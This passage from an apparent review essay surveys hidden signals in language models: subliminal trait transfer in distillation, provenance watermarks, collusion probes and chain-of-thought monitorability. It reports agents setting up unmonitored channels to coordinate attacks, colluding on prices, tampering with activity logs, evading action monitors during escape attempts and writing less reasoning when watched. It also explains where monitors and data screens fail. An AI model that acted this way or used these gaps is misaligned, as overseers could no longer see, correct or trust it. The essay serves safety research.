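The word "reply" in a user's request and the word "reply" in a newsletter then enter the model as perpendicular vectors of the same length. The researchers trained six open models with this change on ordinary instructions, with no examples of misplaced commands. These models scored 12 to 44 points higher on separation than the same models trained with role markers and explanatory prompts, and the quality of most models' answers hardly changed.

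In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found a direction that responds to instructions. In the ordinary version of the model, it was active on 39% of the tokens in sentences inserted into the data, compared with 15% in the rotated version. When they gave those sentences unrotated vectors, the model followed them almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself made the difference. For the method to work, the software must be given the role of each part of the input beforehand, and the method was tested only on single exchanges. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) also adds role signals to the model's intermediate representations, with separate levels for instructions, data and the model's own responses.

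These methods don't require anyone to see or understand the text. This is useful because text that is invisible on screen can reach a model, including characters that mark where a document came from.

### Judging a string that looks meaningless

People can usually tell that a string isn't ordinary prose, but that is weak evidence of hidden meaning, since corrupted files and long identifiers look similar. A string that looks meaningless may still affect a model.

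Asking a model to translate the string is an easy first check. In Duan and colleagues' tests, this recovered the exact original for 56% of the factual strings and 66% of the arithmetic ones. However, those strings came from a search for text that models could translate, so the check may work less well on others. A failed translation doesn't show that the string is meaningless to the model. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the string may also miss an effect that appears only on certain questions.

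The steganographic gap helps here only with a human sentinel, since another model may understand the string as well as the receiver does.

A model's internal activity may offer a better warning. Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained simple classifiers on this activity that distinguished evil twins from ordinary prompts with high accuracy, even though the two led to similar answers. They tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and such a classifier can show that a string is unusual but not what it means. It would also be unlikely to flag the sentence in the school newsletter, which is ordinary English.

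## Signals in training data and between models

The strings in the previous section affect a model while it reads them. Text can also affect a model through training, which changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Developers often train one model, the *student*, on text written by another model, the *teacher*, a practice called *distillation*. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits.

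### From random numbers to a favourite animal

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. The researchers give a teacher model standing instructions, known as a *system prompt*, which state that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues number sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". A filter discards every answer that contains anything besides three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers without showing it the instructions about cats. They then ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each. Some students name cats, in replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

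In the main experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the teacher model had a preference for owls, and the student model developed the same preference after training on numbers the teacher generated. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also occurs when the teacher generates code or chains of thought, and when the teacher's preference comes from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. More serious traits, including misaligned behaviour, can also pass from teacher to student.

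Training on any long list of numbers might shift a model's tastes, so researchers compare the student with one trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. These control students don't acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, which kept the full set but destroyed the order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts that this sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Language models that read the numbers couldn't identify the teacher's preferred animal. When the teacher and the student came from different base models, the trait generally didn't transfer.

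### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the last of these results. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes a small training step towards some trait. If the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, that step cannot move the student away from the teacher on the trait, whatever inputs are used.

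A version of the argument in Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, shows where this comes from. Let t be the teacher's step, meaning the list of changes to its weights, and let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output that the student copies. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about J t. To close the difference, the student adjusts each weight in proportion to its influence on the outputs, so its own step s is

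s ≈ η · average of (Jᵀ J t)

where η is a small positive number and the average runs over the training inputs. The overlap between the two steps is then

t · s ≈ η · average of |J t|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. If the teacher acquired its trait in one *gradient step* (the change of weights that reduces an error fastest), then the trait grows fastest in the direction t, so the student's step must strengthen the trait or leave it unchanged.

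Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's step is (3, 1) in some tiny unit. An unrelated output equal to the first weight minus twice the second then rises by 1. The student is trained only on this rise, which moves its weights in the direction (1, −2). Its second weight moves the wrong way, but the overlap with the teacher's step is still positive, at 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1. In a student with different starting weights, the same output might equal the second weight minus twice the first, so raising it would move the weights in the direction (−2, 1). Even if the trait still lay along (3, 1), the overlap would be −5, and copying the teacher would weaken the trait.

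The theorem assumes the same architecture, the same starting weights, and steps small enough that outputs change in proportion to weights. The overlap can still be zero, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of the trait will transfer. Real training also takes many steps, after which the square no longer appears. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the guaranteed push survives over many steps, but is mixed with other terms without that guarantee.

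### Recognising digits after training on noise

The cleanest test of the theorem uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated Cloud and colleagues' experiment with 100 random starting points. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learned from images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It never saw a digit or a label, yet it classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

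Kitkana and Arora also measured the overlap between the student's updates and the direction that would improve digit recognition. It was positive on 78% of the steps but tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). When they removed this overlap from each update, accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student still copied the extra outputs just as well. Most of the student's ability to recognize digits evidently came from this slight overlap, accumulated over many steps.

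How close the teacher stays to the starting point matters in practice. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, varied the teacher's learning rate, which controls how far its weights move at each step. At a rate of 0.0003, the teacher recognised 94.3% of digits and its student 54.3%. At 0.01, the teacher recognised 94.8%, but its student's score fell to 10.4%. The three extra outputs still held almost as much information about the digits (1.79 bits, compared with 1.84), but the student could no longer use it because the teacher's weights had drifted too far from the shared start.

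### What carries the trait in a language model

One early explanation was *token entanglement*. A language model computes the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens from a vector with far fewer dimensions, so making one token more likely also makes some unrelated tokens more likely. Zur and colleagues (2025) found that telling a model it loves owls raised the probability of "087", and that prompting it with a number could raise the probability of an animal's name.

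Schrodi and colleagues then trained students only on tokens that weren't entangled with the animal, and the preference still transferred. They traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the few places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. When they left these tokens out of training, the effect disappeared. This result is stronger because it identifies something the effect depends on, but it doesn't explain why a student that learns those numbers ends up liking owls.

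Blank and colleagues offer a mechanism based on steering vectors, like the ones that turned a smile into a frown. They calculated the vector as the difference between a model's average internal activity with and without a prompt such as "You love cats". When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, nearly all of the effect vanished, even though the prompt was still there. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the numbers still transmitted the preference. Training gave the student a similar vector.

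On this account, the vector makes the model prefer cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. A copy of the model can best reproduce those shifts by acquiring the vector, and so it acquires the preference too. In another model, the same shifts would be tied to something else. The account also predicts failures of transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector didn't make Qwen2.5-7B name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences either.

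If the link between cats and certain numbers is an accident of the model's weights, changing the weights should affect it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights strengthened the effect, but this result comes from a single version of the test.

Other results suggest that what carries the signal differs between models. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then took sequences from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw at the biased teacher's frequencies, so the order could carry no signal. These artificial sequences transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in three variants of the small model Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models with a billion parameters. These results are hard to reconcile with the shuffling result for GPT-4.1 nano unless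 the signal lies more in the numbers themselves for some models and more in their order for others. A frequency count might therefore reveal a biased teacher in some cases, but the overseer would first have to know how often an unbiased one uses each number.

### A fragile effect, or a general one

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. Most of these experiments use *LoRA*, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

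The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one set of runs, a Qwen student trained with its default prompt ("You are Qwen…") named the wolf its favourite animal 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. The same student named it only 12.9% of the time with an empty prompt, and 19.9% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. But a student trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf 97.9% of the time. The add-on had apparently tied the preference to the words surrounding the numbers. Schrodi and colleagues also found that paraphrasing prompts could weaken the effect. A developer who tests a student with one prompt could easily miss a trait that appears with another.

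Tang and colleagues found the effect in settings where earlier work had not. It occurred in Pythia-160M even when they trained all the weights. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, though it was much weaker. In their main comparison, they counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student. The table shows how common these students were and how far their probability for the animal typically exceeded that of a matched control.

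| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
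| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights clearly help a great deal, but transfer can happen without them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only cases where the starting weights match. The models here are small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed training so long that the students got worse at ordinary language.

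Tang and colleagues also tried a method that developers increasingly use. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The student receives much more information this way, including the teacher's probabilities for animal words that never appear in the text.

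Calling the whole effect a LoRA artefact therefore seems too strong. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that explanation. Two Llama models showed almost no subliminal learning under the usual training recipe, but the data did contain the signal, because the models picked it up when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained only the vectors that represent the input tokens.

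### How this differs from a coded message

Unlike the prisoners' communication in Simmons's story, subliminal learning doesn't need a message to send, a key, or a recipient who works out the meaning. The student model's preference for owls changes because training on the numbers changes its weights. The student doesn't decode the numbers, and merely having them in its prompt doesn't give it the preference.

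It is slightly less clear whether the teacher intends to transmit the preference. The usual prompt asks it to "imbue" its answers with its love for the animal, so one could argue that it is trying to. But the teachers that Blank and colleagues steered with a vector also transmitted the preference, without any such request. It makes little sense to speak of intentions in the digit network.

This also means that the steganographic gap, at least as Anwar and colleagues measured it, can't detect subliminal learning. They compare how much a text helps two readers, and these numbers probably help neither. An overseer would have to train two student models on the text and compare the students instead.

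### Screening data before training

A student model can learn a trait from a teacher even when every mention of the trait has been removed from its training data. Madl trained students to match a teacher's probabilities after removing the name of a commercial entity, such as a brand, from the training targets. The students' probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, roughly 2,500 times its earlier level. They learned the preference from tokens whose output vectors resembled that of the missing name.

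Hu and colleagues developed a screening method, SALVE, that looks for the instruction the teacher was following. For a candidate system prompt s, they compute

loss(s) = average of −log P(answer | question, s)

using the original model. On average, the loss is lowest for the teacher's actual prompt, because the excess for any other prompt is a relative entropy, the measure Cachin used, and that can't be negative. In principle, then, the numbers identify the prompt, but nobody can try every possible prompt.

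SALVE approximates the search in three stages. It first puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and tunes them until the model predicts the data well. Next, it asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words. The model often gives a generic answer, so SALVE builds the answer sentence by sentence, each time keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

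SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on numbers from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method of the same kind did so in 7 of 20. Seven variants of other search methods never named the animal, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples of the data and proposed prompts. When Hu and colleagues mixed in unrelated numbers, SALVE named the animal at about the same concentrations at which student models began to acquire the preference.

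They also tested SALVE on real preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Other researchers had found a way to select pairs that look innocent but make a model flattering or malicious. For nearly all the models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that reflected the trait, while prompts from randomly chosen pairs almost never did.

SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. Hu and colleagues suggest that a prompt can't express everything that a change of weights can, so some of the effect is lost when it is translated into a prompt. The method also requires access to a model's internals, and the experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters.

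Madl tested a screen that takes less compute, which checks whether the student's first training step would point in the direction that the teacher moved. It predicted transfer almost perfectly in digit networks, but it did not work for single-word preferences in language models, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected a tendency to agree with users. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

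### Invisible marks that reveal who used a text

Writers can also put signals into their work on purpose, to check whether a company has trained a model on it, since they usually can't inspect the training data. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark documents with invisible characters, so that readers see exactly the original text.

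Each mark consists of eight groups of four invisible characters. The first five groups form a cue and the last three form a reply. The software scatters most of the cue between the words of one part of a document. It scatters the end of the cue, along with the reply, between the words of the next part. A model that trains on enough marked documents learns that the reply follows the cue. To test a model, the owner sends it text that contains the cue but not the reply and checks whether the reply appears in the output.

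To guard against false accusations, a trusted third party gives the owner K marks, and the owner picks one at random to use. During the audit, the owner tests all K. If the model never saw the documents, the used mark has no advantage over the others, so it ranks first with a probability of at most 1/K. With 100 marks, the risk of a false accusation is at most 1%. The unused marks avoid the problem of the missing reference distribution, because they show how the used mark would score if the model had never seen the documents.

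The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on collections of blog posts, poems and news articles. In most cases, 40 of the 1,000 documents carried a mark. They tested five marks for each combination of model and collection, and detected 29 of the 30 (96.7%). In more than 100,000 trials with unused marks, no model produced the reply.

Detection requires enough marked documents. Mistral gave the reply in 28% of attempts with 40 marked blog posts and in 43% with 50. If attempts were independent, all 40 attempts in an audit would fail only about twice in a million audits at the 28% rate. That figure is too optimistic, because one mark in the news articles never produced its reply, even though the same calculation put the chance of such a failure near zero. Some marks are evidently harder for a model to learn than others.

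The marks survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data, as well as publication on sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub. A developer who set out to remove them would succeed. The study covers only fine-tuning with small add-ons, so it is unclear whether a model would retain such marks from the far larger body of text used in its initial training.

This signal is much closer to a classic secret message than subliminal learning is, because a sender intends it and a reader knows what to look for. Software can also find it easily, whereas the number sequences in subliminal learning contain nothing out of place.

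### Models that coordinate with each other

Agents that work together read each other's text, so they could use hidden meaning in it to coordinate against the wishes of the people who run them. Researchers call this *secret collusion*. In experiments by Mathew and colleagues (2024), training pressure led models to hide simple messages without being instructed to. Agents may not need messages to coordinate. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that language models pricing for competing firms set prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude.

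In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in the agents' internal activity. They trained probes on simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to push for a particular outcome. A probe scored each agent, and the researchers used several formulas to combine the scores into a group score. They then tried the probes on a blackjack game in which colluding players told each other about the cards through public signals.

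Each result is the probability that a detector ranks a random colluding group above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best formula for each of four open models scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on the blackjack games. Monitors that read only the transcripts couldn't tell the groups apart unless they had examples of this kind of signalling. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games when its examples came instead from the committee data used to train the probes.

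These scores may measure collusion less well than they appear to. In the committee data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that received the instruction and refused. A probe of the published kind couldn't distinguish refusers from colluders, scoring 0.46. Another published method, which flags agents whose activity looks unusual, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. A probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained with refusers among its examples scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from what the agents had read.

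Probes do seem to detect some sign of the decision itself. When agents with identical instructions chose freely whether to join in, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. That is too weak for practical use, because at a threshold that raised false alarms in 1% of honest groups, it caught 45% of the attempts. Probes scored 0.995 on agents that had acquired the goal through fine-tuning, with no instruction, but they may have detected some other trace of that fine-tuning.

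Rose and colleagues had a related difficulty with uninstructed collusion. In one environment, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Probes trained on instructed collusion worked only partly in environments where the collusion was uninstructed, which are probably closer to what a developer would face.

Overseers can also watch what a group does. Existing tools compare the outcomes agents reach with those that would have served the group better, or map who interacts with whom. Timing seriously limits this approach. In the committees that Mohsin and Rahman studied, a simple rule based on votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. Reading the discussion didn't help much either, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the option in public. The best detector they could build from public positions caught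 5% of attempts at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

The clearest field case so far is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Rose and colleagues, citing METR, describe agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but set up unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate attacks on outside systems. Using such channels doesn't require hiding meaning in ordinary text, and a monitor that read the approved channels perfectly would still have missed the exchanges.

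## Hidden meaning in models' written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, each token it produces becomes input for the ones after it, so the chain of thought serves partly as working notes for the model. Overseers read these notes to find out what the model is doing. But training mostly rewards the final answer, which can be right even if no one else could follow the notes.

### Odd words and unreadable passages

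Users of OpenAI's reasoning models normally see only a summary of the reasoning. Schoen and colleagues (2025) worked with o3's raw reasoning for *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* and found that certain words kept appearing where they don't fit ordinary English usage. These included "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "vantage", sometimes several in a row, and "watchers", apparently the model's term for whoever might be checking its work. Because all of these are real English words, a gibberish filter would not catch them.

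In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 models and found that many, though not Claude, sometimes wrote passages of reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could understand. These models then returned to readable prose for the final answer. Legibility got worse on harder questions, where an overseer would most want to see the reasoning.

It is less clear whether illegible passages help the model. Models' accuracy fell by 53% when they had to answer from only the legible parts of their reasoning. But when a model answered the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more or less likely to be right than the others.

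The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of hidden meaning than it looks. Cutting passages out of a worked solution may remove a number that the model needs later, and it leaves a broken text unlike anything the model would write. Text can also help a model without meaning anything, because each extra token lets the model do more computation. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer competition maths problems without written reasoning. It got about 77% right. When the researchers added a count from 1 to 500 after each problem, its accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, although the count contained no information about the problem. An illegible passage could help in the same way.

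### Residue, shorthand or concealment

The least worrying explanation for o3's odd words is that they are a side effect of training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote before a rewarded answer, including words that didn't contribute to it. A word that happened to appear in a few successful attempts could therefore become a habit. If that is the whole explanation, deleting "overshadow" or replacing it with another word should not change o3's answers.

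The words could also be a private shorthand. Doctors' notes are often unreadable to patients, usually only because the doctor was saving time. Similarly, o3 might use "disclaim" for a step that would take a whole sentence to write out. If so, the word should have a fairly consistent meaning, deleting it should make o3's reasoning somewhat worse, and a copy of o3 should interpret it better than an unrelated model of similar ability.

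The model might instead be using the words to keep overseers from understanding. They would be a poor disguise, since a strange word repeated three times in a row attracts attention. Karpov, who studies steganography in language models, objects to calling legible words with shifted meanings steganography. The definitions in Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, support his objection. The paper defines *steganographic reasoning* as working through a problem inside text that appears to be about something else, and *encoded reasoning* as reasoning in a form that others can't read, with no attempt to make it look like ordinary text. A paragraph full of "overshadow" doesn't appear to be about something else, so it is at most encoded reasoning.

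Residue and shorthand both fit the known examples better than concealment does. Telling them apart would take experiments on the words themselves, such as paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the answers change. The steganographic gap could help rule out residue, but it would be positive for both shorthand and concealment, because it measures who can use a text, not why the text is hard to read. The distinction matters less for a monitor, which can't check a passage it can't follow, whatever the cause.

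### Why hard problems end up in the text

The case for reading a model's chain of thought depends on the model needing to write it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two roles a chain of thought can play. It may be a rationalisation of an answer the model would have given anyway, in which case the model can leave out anything it likes. Or it may be part of the computation, in which case any steps the model can't reach the answer without writing out have to be in the text.

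Emmons and colleagues expect some kinds of severe harm to require this sort of complex reasoning. They repeated earlier experiments in which models had misbehaved without mentioning it, but made the misbehaviour harder to carry out. The models then had to reason through it in writing, where a monitor could see it. With considerable help, models could still learn to obscure their intentions.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives an architectural reason why long chains of reasoning have to go through the text. In a standard language model, each layer can use only the results of the layer below it, either at the current token or at earlier ones. Suppose a model has 80 layers. However long the prompt is, no chain of steps that each depend on the one before can have more than 80 links before the model writes something. Once it writes a token, that token enters at the bottom layer and the next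 chain can build on it. For a model with L layers that writes n tokens before its answer, this gives

longest chain ≈ L × (n + 1)

With 80 layers and 1,000 written tokens, the limit rises from 80 links to about 80,000.

The limit applies only to work that has to happen in sequence. A system that can do many additions at once can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds, by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Many tasks that take a person many steps may be like this, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether a model needs to write to do a given task. Even when it does, the argument doesn't show that it must write in English. Models write readable reasoning mainly because they learned to write from people, and further training can change how they write without removing their need for the text.

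A readable chain of thought can also leave out what an overseer most wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even on tasks where the models needed their written reasoning. This can happen because a model may need the text for one part of a task, such as a calculation, and still not mention the consideration that settled its decision. The study covers only harmless behaviours, in models with up to 31 billion parameters, which is some way from the cases that worry overseers. Its measure also depends on a rather vague idea of which factors were influential, and would give a perfect score to a model that named every factor as influential.

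Korbak (2025), in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, said that the field "got lucky" with models that reason in natural language, and named four ways the luck could end. A model's reasoning could drift away from legible English, so that the model still needed the text but people couldn't read it. Developers could put training pressure directly on the reasoning text, or training aimed at something else could affect it. Models could also start to reason in internal vectors instead of words, which would remove the need for text.

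That last change may have begun. A *looped* model runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. If an 80-layer model ran all its layers four times, the limit on unwritten steps would rise from 80 to 320. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), media reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra is looped, though OpenAI had not categorically confirmed it. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the documentation OpenAI published with the model, mentions the company's use of "recurrent depth", another name for such loops. According to the commentary, OpenAI attributes the drop in monitorability to the model's greater capability and denies that the architecture caused it.

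### Covert reasoning is harder than hidden messages

If a model could reason steganographically, some arguments for its safety would be weaker. In these arguments, a plan of a certain complexity would need written reasoning, so if the transcript contains no such reasoning, the model made no such plan. Schulz and colleagues note that this inference works only if one can rule out that the model hid its reasoning inside text about something else.

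No one has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Schulz and colleagues consider several possible explanations: current training may put little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may have too little control over what they write there, or the skill may be hard to learn. Their own experiments support the last explanation, because models learned to hide messages much more easily than to reason covertly, except when the visible task was especially well suited to hiding information. A model's ability to hide a message in text is therefore not good evidence that it can reason covertly.

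Training pressure could still make the problem worse, because penalising suspicious wording in a model's reasoning can change the wording without changing the model's conduct. Largely for this reason, OpenAI has a policy of not training its frontier models directly on how their reasoning looks. It has broken this policy by accident with some models. OpenAI analysed the effects and found no clear reduction in monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

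### March 2026: little control over reasoning text

To hide something in its reasoning, a model needs some control over how it writes that reasoning. Early evidence was reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study from December 2025, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not materially reduce monitorability.

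Three months later, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) directly tested how well models can control their reasoning text. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from existing tests in science, general knowledge, tool use and software engineering, and adding an instruction about the reasoning text. A model might have to reason only in lower-case letters, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought in which the model follows the instruction.

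None of the 13 models did well, and the frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply and then continued to fail, so they had not misunderstood the instructions. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. An automated search found prompts that gave the models more control over their reasoning on the instructions used in the search, but the improvement mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

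Larger open models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, although the advantage levelled off. All of them had less control when they reasoned for longer. This could be partly because a longer text has more sentences in which to break the rule. A model that breaks it in 1% of sentences will complete 20 sentences without a mistake 82% of the time, but 200 sentences only 13% of the time. A model can therefore score low on long texts and still have fairly good control over each sentence. Low control over the whole text is still reassuring to an overseer looking for a plan that takes many pages to work out, but less so if omitting one sentence would be enough to mislead.

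The researchers cautioned that the test measures whether a model follows a user's instruction, and that a model with its own reasons to avoid scrutiny might try harder or try something the test doesn't include. They described the test as an early warning and said that OpenAI would report the score for its new models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking. They also said they didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

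### November 2026: what makes reasoning harder to monitor

According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought much better than its predecessor and can accomplish much more without one. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) describes the debate that followed in September, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race into "unmonitorability".

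Pachocki is also one of the researchers behind OpenAI's study of 10 November, the one that linked unwritten reasoning to better prediction of text. The study measures prediction by *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp( −average of log P(next token | text so far) )

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it picked at random from eight options each time. Developers have spent years trying to lower perplexity because models with lower perplexity also tend to perform better at nearly everything else.

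Learning to predict text plausibly teaches a model to reason without writing the reasoning down, because much of what people write gives the result without the working. A textbook prints answers at the back, and a chess column gives the winning move but not the thinking behind it. To predict these results well, a model has to do some of the work internally. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence from several sources that the perplexity of base models is strongly correlated with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation doesn't prove that perplexity is the cause, since newer models differ in many ways at once. But if the connection holds, developers can't avoid the resulting loss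 of monitorability just by leaving the reasoning text alone during later training.

OpenAI's findings on control are harder to reconcile. In March, its researchers reported that reinforcement learning on mathematics had cut the control score of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, by more than a factor of ten. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase control. Both may be right, because training on mathematics alone gives a model no practice in following instructions about style, whereas commercial models are trained on many kinds of task, some of which may reward following such instructions. The November study also found that training on text written by models influences control, and that text could include reasoning that already follows instructions. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises a different concern about training data, which is that it may now contain many accounts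 of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

### Reasoning that isn't there

Neither of the two abilities that OpenAI measured is a latent modality. Computation that a model doesn't write down and topics that it leaves out of its reasoning when asked both leave nothing in the transcript to decode.

Both abilities still reduce what an overseer can learn from a transcript. The ability to calculate internally also gives a model less use for hidden meaning, because it has no need to conceal working that it doesn't have to write down. It would need to hide its reasoning in text only for problems too long to do internally, so steganographic reasoning becomes less useful as the range of those problems shrinks. Control over the text, however, makes hidden meaning more feasible. A model that can keep to a rule for thousands of words, even one as innocent as writing in lower case, has one of the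 abilities that a hidden code would require.

### December 2026: the trend across models

The broadest measurements so far come from AISI, which tests frontier models before their release. Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties behind monitorability since May 2026, when AISI published a warning that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. A Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), compares one finding to mental arithmetic. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty for people, not of how long the models took.

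AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found a similar effect of length in March. AISI limits the finding to tests with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

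In the weakest of AISI's simulated test environments, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs. Because the monitor didn't read the model's reasoning, the result doesn't show that anything was hidden there.

Models also seem to respond to being watched. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon mentioned in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. In March, a similar warning had only slightly increased models' control over their reasoning. The tests are too different to compare directly, but writing less is probably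 much easier than following a stylistic rule throughout, and it would hide a model's reasoning about as well.

Developers' accounts of their models mostly agree with AISI's. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind has said that Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, but that its reasoning remains legible and informative, without spontaneous obfuscation. OpenAI reported a marked fall in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning. In some cases, OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their activity or weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning about these attempts was still transparent. METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in falsifying its reasoning. So reading the surface meaning would still have been informative in the most troubling incidents that OpenAI has described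 in this area.

AISI likewise concludes that monitoring remains useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or that needs long reasoning. Emmons and colleagues made much the same claim in 2025, though the length of reasoning required has changed since then.

### How much a model can do in its head

The jump from 6 to 40 minutes would be a very large change between generations of models, so it is worth asking how firm such numbers are. The forum post on Astra's time horizon puts AISI's estimate at 30 minutes, on mathematics alone, and arrives at a similar figure by a different route. Its researchers gave Astra 37 tests covering mathematics, puzzles, programming, language and other skills, and recorded how often it succeeded without written reasoning on problems that take people different lengths of time. They then fitted a curve of this form:

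P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^s )

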